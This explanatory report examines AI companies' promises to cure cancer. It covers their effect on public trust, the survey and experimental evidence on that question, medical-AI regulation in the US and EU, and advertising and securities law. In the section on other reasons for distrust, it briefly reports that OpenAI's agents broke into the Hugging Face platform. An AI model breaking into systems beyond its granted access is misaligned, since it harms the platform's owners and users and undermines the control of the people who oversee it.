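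Cancer drugs attract especially strong language. In June 2015 Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad searched five days of news for articles that described cancer drugs with any of ten words or phrases, such as "breakthrough", "miracle" and "game changer". They found 94 articles, which applied the words to 36 drugs. Half of those drugs had no FDA approval for any use, and five had no results from patients. Journalists chose the words in 55% of cases and doctors in 27%. The search doesn't show how common such language is in cancer news, because it picked out only articles that used it.

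Such language can also sway doctors. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 300 clinicians summaries of cancer trials that had missed their main goal. Some read the published version, which played up other results, and the others read a version rewritten without the spin. Those who read the published version rated the treatment 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale of 0 to 10. GRAIL's announcement of its blood-test trial similarly played up the favourable secondary result by putting it in the headline.

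Promises from the heads of AI companies reach the public more directly. Anthropic published its video itself, and there was no paper for journalists to compare with the sentence about cancer. More careful press offices would help only if the company wanted to be careful.

### What bold promises bring in and what they cost

Defenders of bold promises argue that such promises attract money and talented people to hard problems. The history of American cancer research supports the claim about money. In December 1969, campaigners ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer and suggesting the country's 200th birthday, in 1976, as a goal. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later. Between 1971 and 1976, the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled, and it more than doubled when adjusted for inflation.

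The cure did not arrive by 1976, and the death rate kept rising until 1991. Some of the money went into a search for viruses that cause human cancer, which found far fewer than its supporters had hoped. But in 1976 scientists studying a chicken tumour virus discovered that its cancer gene had come from normal cells. That work led to the modern understanding of proto-oncogenes, and eventually to drugs that target them. Although the promise was badly wrong about the date, it helped fund some valuable research.

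There is less evidence that promises attract talent. Jonah Cool, a cell biologist at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that Amodei's 2024 essay had inspired him. This is one person's account, and that essay included its conditions, so his account gives no reason to think that leaving them out attracts more people.

One claimed harm is false hope. In a randomised experiment by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015), about 600 Americans read short descriptions of a new drug. Of those who read only the facts, 11% judged the drug very or completely effective, compared with 25% of those who read the same facts in a description that also called the drug a "breakthrough". The experiment measured beliefs about an invented situation, so it does not show that patients made worse decisions. TechSpot repeats an anecdote from Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, that some AI researchers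 have taken up smoking because they are so sure that AI will cure cancer. That would be a very direct harm if true, but the only source cited here is Sankar's account.

Misdirected money is easier to document for products than for speeches. MD Anderson's Watson project and early mammography software both received large sums before a trial had shown the promised results. It is unknown whether the money would otherwise have been better spent, since a hospital that turns down a doubtful program might spend the money on nurses or on another doubtful program.

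## What cancer promises do to public trust in AI

Critics also say that bold promises reduce public trust in AI. This is hard to check because "trust in AI" covers several attitudes. A patient may trust the software that helps read her mammogram, but she also has views about the companies that build AI, about AI in general, and about the scientists whose studies her doctor relies on. She can be glad that software checks her scan and still believe that the company that made it would mislead her to sell shares.

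A broken promise about cancer could damage any of these attitudes. People who stop trusting AI companies may vote for stricter rules, and those who lose trust in screening software may skip a test that would have found their tumour.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and to distrust the rest. By that standard, more trust is not always better. The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings because they thought an AI product had produced them trusted it too much, and the Kenyan clinicians who ignored good alerts trusted theirs too little. Suppose a hospital offers one program that works and one that doesn't. An advertising campaign that raises patients' willingness to use both from 50% to 70% increases trust without helping patients tell the two apart. They would gain more from information that raised their willingness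 to use the working program to 70% and cut their willingness to use the other to 20%.

### AI in general and the companies behind it

Americans are wary of AI, though how wary they appear depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% think it does more good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about day-to-day life and found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Much of the difference is probably because 52% of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts of harm and good", an option Quinnipiac did not list.

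Most of the detailed surveys are American, and attitudes differ in other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports less concern about AI in many of the 24 other countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. The public relations firm Edelman reported in November 2025 that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

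Trust in companies that build or use AI is low. Gallup asked how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% a year earlier. That question covered all businesses that use AI, including banks and shops. Anthropic (2026) asked specifically about AI companies in a YouGov survey of 51,993 people in late 2025. Only 15% trusted these companies to decide how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government (20%) or independent experts (43%). Some of the other 85% may think the companies are competent but not want them to decide alone.

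Americans trust scientists much more. In October 2024, 76% told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest.

### AI in medicine

Americans are more open to AI in medical research than in most other areas. In a 2025 Pew survey, 66% said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, while only 27% said the same about governing the country (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

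They are less comfortable when AI affects their own treatment. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) asked 2,518 people to imagine that a doctor gave them a promising treatment and they later found out AI had recommended it. Finding this out would make 45% feel worse about what the doctor had told them and 13% feel better. A smaller poll for Ohio State University's medical centre suggests that acceptance is falling. Of 1,007 adults interviewed in January 2026, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024 (SSRS, 2026).

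Few Americans can base their opinions of medical AI on care they know involved it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 16% of Americans knew of a doctor or other provider using AI in their care, while 46% were unsure. News stories and company announcements may therefore strongly influence what people think medical AI can do.

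In Pew's 2024 surveys, 84% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of 5,410 adults in the general public. This gap does not show that the public is wrong, because Pew chose the experts for their work on AI, not medicine, and many of them earn their living from AI.

Studies of patients and people eligible for screening show a strong preference for keeping a doctor involved:

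| Study | People surveyed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ongena and colleagues, 2021 | 922 Dutch women | 78% said a human must check AI's reading of a mammogram |
| Khullar and colleagues, 2022 | 926 Americans | 55% were comfortable with AI reading a chest X-ray, 31% with AI diagnosing cancer |
| Ozcan and colleagues, 2025 | 518 mammography patients in Texas | About 71% wanted AI as a second reader, and fewer than 5% accepted AI alone |

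The Swedish MASAI trial met this preference, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. None of the three studies focused on people being treated for cancer, whose views could differ in either direction because they have more to gain from a new treatment and more to lose from a mistake.

### Whether people believe the promise

Curing disease is Americans' top hope for AI. Anthropic's survey offered 17 possible hopes, and 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's in their top three. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36%. These answers don't show how many people expect AI to deliver a cure.

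There is less evidence on what people expect. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that a majority of the 1,604 adults in a mid-2026 Economist/YouGov poll agreed AI would alleviate suffering. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,517 adults how likely it was that a cure for cancer would be discovered in their lifetime. If the answers are listed in the usual order, 44% considered it likely and 45% unlikely, but the question did not mention AI.

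Most people also do not think AI in general is overhyped. When Pew asked people who had heard of AI how it had been described, 22% said it had been made a bigger deal than it really is, 38% said a smaller deal, and 38% said the descriptions were about right. The question did not separate AI's benefits from its dangers, so someone who fears AI could also have chosen "a smaller deal."

Two recent studies tested promises more directly, though neither used a claim about curing cancer. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 2,716 people about a statement by leaders in government and the technology industry that AI will create productivity "that benefits everyone". Of those surveyed, 36% trusted the statement and 56% distrusted it. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the survey a messaging document for the Democratic Party and objects to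 the design of its questions. The criticism has some merit, because the survey's last slide ranks topics by how much they increase support for Democrats. But this question offered a balanced range of answers.

In the other study, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using dial tests, in which people continuously signal their reaction to a message. One script made the optimistic case for AI, but participants did not believe many of its "miraculous claims" about rapidly improving health and longevity, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The research was meant to find effective arguments for safety rules, so the optimistic script may have been less persuasive than supporters of that case could have made it. Focus groups also cannot show what share of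 the public would react the same way.

### Other reasons for distrust

If cancer promises were a major cause of distrust in AI, distrust should have grown as the promises became more common. Pew Research Center has asked the same basic question since 2021, though the wording differed slightly in the first year. The latest figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults.

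| Date of survey | More concerned than excited about AI | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the first half of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Amodei's essay appeared in October 2024, and Ellison, Altman and Hassabis made their best-known claims about disease in 2025, so these promises cannot explain that rise. Overall concern has barely moved since, and Gallup's measure of trust in businesses even improved between 2023 and 2025. However, concern differs from distrust, and a promise may reduce trust only once people notice that it hasn't been kept. All of these surveys also came before Amodei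 told investors in November 2026 that cancer would soon be a relic of the past.

When people explain their concerns about AI, they rarely mention overstated promises. Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason. The most common answers were that AI weakens human abilities and relationships (27%), that it makes information less accurate (18%) and that humans may lose control of it (17%). Another 9% said they did not trust AI or technology companies, mostly because they considered AI unproven. Pew's list of reasons has no category for exaggerated claims. But the question was about risk, and each person gave only a main reason, so disappointment over unmet promises could still play a smaller part.

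Fear for jobs fits the recent figures better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. The two trends could have a common cause, but young people starting their careers have an obvious reason to worry. In the Blue Rose survey, 67% distrusted leaders who said AI would not cause widespread job losses, a larger share than distrusted the promise of shared benefits.

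General distrust of powerful institutions also affects trust in AI. Blue Rose found that 64% of Americans think the country is "rigged for the elite", and people who believe that will probably doubt any executive who promises a cure. Party loyalty has an effect too. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% of adults lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. But the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both groups could hear the same promises about cancer, so the change of president in 2025 more plausibly explains why they moved in opposite directions.

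Some commentators blame the warnings instead. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that a company that keeps talking about safety makes people think of danger. Airlines learned this long ago and removed the word "safety" from their advertisements. The analogy is reasonable, but it is not a test of how people react to AI companies. In the first round of the Engagious groups, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but conservatives hardly at all.

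In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed speculative in the first round now seemed plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two rounds at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if people believe warnings more readily when they have a real example, the same may be true of promises.

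HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a milder explanation for the fall in the poll by Ohio State's medical centre. Ravi Tripathi, a doctor and the centre's chief informatics officer, attributes it to the natural hype cycle of any new technology, in which early excitement gives way to disappointment and later to more realistic expectations. This is one version of the broken-promise explanation, but the poll does not show which promises, if any, disappointed people.

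### Amodei's post and the replies

On 15 August 2026, Amodei replied on X to critics who said his warnings had turned the public against AI. He agreed that the public viewed AI negatively but called the cause "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people have long suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that AI was only the latest example.

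He did not think advertising could repair this, because the cancer promise had become a cliché that most people consider deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

No published poll seems to have tested the claim that most people consider the cancer promise deceptive. Amodei's broader explanation has more support, since many Americans think the system is rigged. But he had an interest in an explanation that didn't blame his own warnings.

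An OpenAI employee replied that results would not be enough to earn public trust, because the drug industry constantly delivers medical advances and is still among the least trusted industries. According to Constantin, she wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a frequent critic of Anthropic, argued that the only way forward was to make AI widely available.

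If AI produced a very good cancer drug, patients would probably take it without thinking any better of the company behind it. Most American adults take prescription drugs, yet in 2023, two years after COVID-19 vaccines became widely available, fewer than one in five Americans told Gallup that they had a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry. Patients trust the pill, or the doctor who prescribed it, more than they trust the manufacturer.

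Amodei also wrote, as quoted by Ma, that for public credibility, honesty about risks is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring risks that people already sense. Researchers have tested similar claims outside AI.

### Experiments on exaggeration and admitted doubt

Exaggerated news stories make readers more hopeful about a treatment, at least at first. In three randomised trials that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published in 2019, 900 patients and carers read news stories about drug studies. Half read stories with spin, which made the results look better than they were, and half read versions without it. Readers then rated how likely the treatment was to help patients on a scale of 0 to 10, and spin raised the average rating by about two points. The trials did not measure how later learning the truth affected readers' trust.

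Admitting uncertainty seems to do little damage to public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants read a statistic as a single number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that the number was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. The statistics covered topics such as unemployment and migration. A forecast about curing cancer is much less certain, so admitting doubt about it could reduce trust more.

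Admitting doubt may increase trust in cancer news. Jakob Jensen (2008) gave 601 people news articles about cancer research, some of which described the study's limitations. Readers considered the scientists and journalists more trustworthy when the article included the limitations, and also when the researchers themselves stated them instead of outside scientists. This suggests that stating his conditions in the investor video might not have reduced the general public's trust in Amodei, although investors may react differently.

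Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that margins of error and similar technical limits usually did no harm, while disagreement between experts often did. An exaggerated promise can create such disagreement because doctors feel obliged to contradict it in public. Someone who reads about the dispute may conclude that nobody knows what AI can do for cancer, even though the two sides agree on much of the evidence.

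A 2022 experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues comes closest to testing how a broken promise affects trust. They showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One group read a confident version and the other one that described the uncertainty. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government fell further in the group that had read the confident version, with an effect size of d = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56).

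The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.34 means that a random person from the confident group has about a 60% chance of losing more trust than a random person from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is modest, but it came from a single short announcement.

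Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Playing down uncertainty could raise short-term support for policies based on the forecasts, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also lowered trust in some cases.

These results support the idea that a confident promise is riskier than a cautious one, but cancer promises differ from the experiments. Participants saw the contradiction within minutes. If a promise for 2036 fails, it will fail slowly, and many people will have forgotten who made it. People who already distrust AI companies also have little trust left to lose.

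Past promises about cancer provide only weak evidence of how failed promises affect public trust. The American deadlines for ending cancer in 1976 and 2015 both passed unmet, yet the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community stayed near 40% from the 1970s to the late 2010s, according to the General Social Survey. Confidence in medicine fell from about 60% to below 40%. Failed promises may have contributed to that decline, but so may rising medical bills, and confidence in many other institutions fell too.

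### How to test the cancer promise itself

No published experiment appears to have tested how AI companies' promises about cancer affect trust in AI. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning adults to four groups. The first would read that AI will make cancer a relic of the past within ten years. The second would read the same hope, along with the conditions it depends on and the probability that it will come true. The third would read about an actual result, such as that of the Phase III melanoma vaccine trial. The fourth would read something unrelated.

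All four groups would then answer separate questions about a medical tool, AI companies, AI in general and scientists. Next, they would read about missed deadlines for curing cancer and answer the same questions again. The deadlines would be real, to avoid deceiving anyone. A month later, the groups would answer the questions a third time to show whether any effect lasted.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the usual formula is:

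people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the one in the vaccine experiment (d = 0.34) would take about 136 people per group. One clip probably has a smaller effect, because people see hundreds of messages about AI. Detecting a d of 0.1 would take 1,568 people per group, or about 6,300 in all, an eighth of the number Anthropic surveyed in 2025.

The study should also measure whether people's trust is well placed. Participants could read about two tools, one that has done well in a randomised trial and one that nobody has tested on patients, and say how willing they would be to use each. The best message would produce the largest gap in favour of the tested tool. A promise that made people equally keen on both would raise trust in a harmful way.

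### Disappointment with tools that work

Excessive distrust can also do harm. In the vaccine experiment, trust and intention to be vaccinated both fell more among people who had read the confident announcement (again d = 0.34), even though the vaccine worked. Similarly, people disappointed by promises of a cure could reject medical AI that works if they came to regard all of it as hype.

The survey evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that adults who are more concerned than excited about AI are far less likely to use chatbots for health questions. Their concern may keep them away, or using chatbots may have made other people less worried. Avoiding a chatbot is also not always a loss, since people in the British experiment with language models did no better with one than with their usual sources.

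Distrust of AI could do more serious harm in screening, because women who stay away lose a test that is known to save lives. Suppose 70,000 women in a region normally attend mammography, and 5,000 of them stay away because they do not want AI involved. At the MASAI trial's detection rate without AI, 5 per 1,000, screening would have found cancer in about 25 of those 5,000. Among the 65,000 who still attend, AI support might find 91 more cancers than ordinary reading would (1.4 per 1,000). It is unclear whether that gain outweighs the loss, because nobody knows how many of the extra 91 would ever have caused harm. There is no evidence yet that AI has reduced attendance anywhere, and programmes that introduce it could check by comparing attendance before and after.

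Hospitals must decide what to tell these women about AI. Yam and colleagues found that 81% of Americans want to know if AI analyses their scans, but the news may put some women off screening. Keeping quiet could protect attendance for a while, but patients might lose more trust if they found out later. A screening programme could instead say in its invitation letter that a radiologist still reads every mammogram, and randomly vary the wording to learn which version leads the most women to attend.

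## How promises reach regulators, lawmakers and investors

A regulator has to authorize AI-supported mammography software for sale before a hospital can offer it. Public promises about curing cancer play no formal part in that decision. They are more likely to influence politicians, who set public funding and write the rules, and investors, who choose which companies to fund.

### American routes to market

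The FDA sorts medical devices by risk and has three main routes to market. The counts in the table come from RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals, and cover the 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by August 2024.

| Route | Used for | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 877 |
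| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, under rules the FDA writes for that kind of device | 22 |
| Premarket approval | Devices with the highest risk | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | 4 |

Most AI devices on the FDA's list still get there through the 510(k) route. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices listed by the end of 2025 had used it. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

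Regulators can move a type of device to an easier review route as they gain experience with it. Early mammography software needed premarket approval. In January 2020 the FDA put such programs in its moderate-risk class, so new ones can now use the 510(k) route. The maker must still show that radiologists read images better with the program than without it, usually by testing radiologists on stored images, but does not have to show that patients live longer.

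A De Novo decision also helps competitors, who can then claim equivalence to the new device. In 2021 the FDA authorised GI Genius, a type of colonoscopy software, partly because of a randomised trial in which doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55% of patients with it and 42% without it. Makers of later software could compare their products with GI Genius instead of running a similar trial.

Makers of medical software used to need a new FDA application for many updates. Under a 2022 US law, they can instead submit a plan that describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can release those updates without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. These plans suit machine learning because a maker can retrain a model in weeks, but the tests in them will usually measure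 accuracy, not clinical benefit.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that advises doctors. A 2016 law exempts some of this software from medical device rules, provided it does not analyse medical images and doctors can check the basis for its advice. The FDA had limited the exemption to programs that offer several options. It now also intends not to enforce those rules for programs that give a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. A successor to Watson for Oncology might therefore reach hospitals without FDA review, but a program that reads mammograms would still need it.

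Laboratories that design and run their own blood tests, as GRAIL does with Galleri, have long sold them without FDA review. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to end this, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. GRAIL is seeking premarket approval anyway.

### European routes to market

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies, supervised by national authorities, check most medical software before it goes on sale. Since May 2021, the Medical Device Regulation has put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least a middle risk class, and in a higher one if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient. Many older programs had been in the lowest class, where makers could certify their own products.

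The maker must provide a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies as well as its own. The regulation counts better diagnosis and patient management as clinical benefits. A maker can therefore satisfy the European rules, like the American ones, without showing that patients live longer.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for medical AI devices that must be assessed by a notified body. The act originally gave makers until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028, and a month later it proposed taking medical devices out of the act's main rules for high-risk AI, to avoid regulating them twice. Under either proposal, makers would still need a clinical evaluation, which the EU's medical device rules require.

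### AI in drug development

An AI-designed drug must pass the same trials as any other. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) restates that regulators authorise drugs based on their quality, efficacy and safety, and only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

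The FDA and EMA principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence about a drug. Under them, companies should define what they are using a model for, document where its data came from, test it with the people who will use it, keep checking it afterwards, and describe its performance and limits in plain language. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA provide guiding principles for AI in drug development*, notes that the document signals what future rules may contain, though it is not formal guidance. Most of these uses fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

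The FDA had given more detail in draft guidance in January 2025. Under the draft, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then judges the risk, which depends on how much the answer relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The greater the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is reliable.

One of the FDA's examples is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to pick out low-risk participants, who could go home. This decision would depend on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high and the company would need strong evidence.

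The FDA's draft excludes drug discovery. A company can use any method to choose a target or design a molecule, because laboratory tests and trials will show whether the molecule is safe and effective. The FDA therefore doesn't slow discovery, which is the part of drug development that AI has sped up most.

The FDA says it has received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016. As DeepTech explains, the AI in a submission may have predicted how the body absorbs a drug, helped to choose a dose, analysed trial results or checked quality in a factory. One drug can also be the subject of several submissions. The figure shows that AI is a common tool in drug development, but readers could easily mistake it for a count of AI-designed drugs.

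### Stargate and the childhood cancer order

Larry Ellison and Sam Altman both spoke of curing cancer at the White House launch of Stargate on 21 January 2025. OpenAI did not mention cancer in its written announcement that day. It justified the planned $500 billion investment by citing American leadership in AI, jobs, economic benefits and national security.

The main decisions came before the speeches, which also suggests that cancer was not the reason for the government's support. The day before the launch, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety and declared an energy emergency, which he later said would help Stargate get electricity. Builders had been working on the first site, in Texas, since 2024. The hope of a cure made the project easier to explain to the public.

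On 30 September 2025, Trump signed an order titled *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer With Artificial Intelligence*. It directs officials to look for ways AI could improve diagnosis, treatment and prevention, starting with the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, which his first administration created in 2019. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), cancer is the leading cause of death from disease among Americans aged 1 to 19, and its incidence has risen by more than 40% since 1975.

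The order promises more in its title than in its instructions. Most of the instructions concern combining data from different sources, predicting how patients will respond to treatment, and designing and recruiting for trials. These aims are sensible because childhood cancers are rare and no single hospital sees many cases. But the order sets no deadline or survival target, and it calls for more investment "from existing Federal funds".

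The health department announced at the same time that it would double the initiative's yearly budget to $100 million, according to the Good Science Project's *AI and Pediatric Cancer Research* (2025). AI was part of the stated reason. But the hope that AI would find cures evidently did not protect cancer research in general. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the National Cancer Institute from about $7.2 billion to $4.5 billion, far more than the initiative gained, though Congress rejected the cut.

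### Cancer as an argument against AI rules

The investor Marc Andreessen made an extreme case against slowing AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and said that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. His firm invests in AI companies and has since helped fund a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

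His argument has some force. Cancer kills about 27,000 people a day. If AI were certain to end cancer and a rule delayed that by three months, about 2.4 million more people would die. This reasoning holds even if trials are long, because a drug discovered three months late will usually also be approved three months late.

But the calculation assumes that AI will succeed and that cancer patients are waiting for the delayed model. Most delays in drug development have other causes. A drug typically spends eight years in trials and review. Halving that would bring it to patients four years sooner, 16 times the time saved by removing a three-month wait for a new AI model. Governments could do both, but someone whose main concern is cancer should put more effort into the trials.

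Lawmakers can also write safety rules that don't restrict most cancer research. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so work on protein structures and mammography software could have continued. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei said many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

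The separation is not complete, because general models can now run the specialised tools, as Claude did when it designed proteins. Slowing general models would therefore slow some cancer research too. Biology also raises its own safety problems, since knowledge that helps a scientist engineer a virus to attack tumours could help someone else build a weapon. Safeguards strict enough to stop that person will sometimes hinder the scientist. A pause of many years would be harder to defend on these grounds than a short safety review, because it might prevent discoveries that people would not make without AI.

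Opponents of AI regulation sometimes rely mainly on arguments other than cancer. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected to a proposed AI regulator, arguing that models would have to queue for approval and that China would not accept the same limits. In that exchange, curing cancer was brought up by Amodei, who supports regulation. Kahn replies to Sacks that restaurants and carmakers remain competitive despite safety rules. That is a fair answer on competition, but it doesn't show that a particular AI rule would be quick or well designed.

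### What the public wants from regulation

Most Americans support rules for AI in general. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. Of these, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 58% of the public and 56% of AI experts worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% of the public worried that it would go too far.

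Fewer polls cover the regulation of AI in medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024. More than eight in ten thought using AI to assess cancer risk was beneficial, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, so many people evidently want both the medical benefits and the rules.

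These results don't show what people would choose if they had to give up one for the other. The Gallup question mentioned slower development but not slower cures. Support for rules would probably be lower if the question mentioned cancer treatments and higher if it mentioned a recent accident. Researchers could measure both effects by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

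### Whether promises changed officials' decisions

An official who mentions cures may have been persuaded by the promise of them, or may have wanted a popular reason for a decision already made. Telling which would require records from before the decision, or a case in which officials changed course after hearing a promise and had no other obvious reason to. No public document appears to provide either kind of evidence for the AI companies' promises about cancer. The doubled budget for childhood cancer data is the closest case, but that programme was six years old, and the president had already made childhood cancer a priority.

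Promises about particular products have a stronger record of influencing policy. Medicare raised its payment for early mammography software before large studies had shown any benefit. In early February 2026, after years of lobbying by patients' groups and GRAIL, Congress passed a law that lets Medicare cover multi-cancer blood tests. Lawmakers acted in the hope that such tests would save lives, but later that month GRAIL announced that its large English trial had missed its main goal. Congress did not simply accept the makers' claims, however, because the law requires FDA approval before Medicare can cover a test.

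Regulators also act on expectations about AI, though usually narrower ones. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing of antibodies and other drugs, partly by using computer models that predict toxicity. The FDA can check those predictions against what happens in patients, but it could not check a promise to end cancer that way.

The British government responded better to the promise of AI in breast screening. In February 2025 it announced £11 million for a trial with nearly 700,000 women. The announcement was enthusiastic about AI, but the money pays for testing whether the software works well enough to use nationally.

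### Advertising law

American companies need evidence for what they tell consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. For health claims, it expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, which often means trials in people.

The FTC applied this standard to cancer software in 2015, when it brought cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps that rated the risk of melanoma from a photograph of a mole. The FTC said the marketers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma, particularly at an early stage. The settlements required them to have such evidence before making similar claims again. In 2024 the agency announced a series of cases over AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer"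 without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

These cases concerned products that people could already buy. The same rules are much harder to apply to a chief executive's forecast that AI will end cancer, because it does not advertise a test or a treatment. Drug companies face a stricter limit, since FDA rules bar them from promoting a drug that is still in trials as safe or effective. Moderna therefore has to be careful about what it claims for a vaccine with good Phase III results, while an AI company with no drug in trials can speak freely about curing cancer in general.

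### False claims about AI and forecasts to investors

Securities law covers what companies tell people who buy their shares. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. It alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were completing them by hand.

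Those cases concerned what the companies were already doing. In 1995, Congress passed a law to protect companies from being sued whenever an honest forecast turns out wrong. Under that law, found in the U.S. Code as *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit for a forecast if it labelled the statement as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the label and warnings, it is not liable if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

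The protection does not cover forecasts made in connection with a company's initial public offering. It applies only to companies that already had to file regular reports with the SEC when they made the statement. The usual justification is that investors know little about a newly listed company and cannot compare its past forecasts with its results.

Anthropic released its video on 10 November 2026, and its share registration took effect on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). A forecast in the video about the company's business would therefore not have this protection. Amodei's sentence about cancer might not have qualified even if Anthropic had been listed for years, because it was a forecast about the world, and the statute defines forward-looking statements mainly as projections of a company's finances and its plans for its own operations and products.

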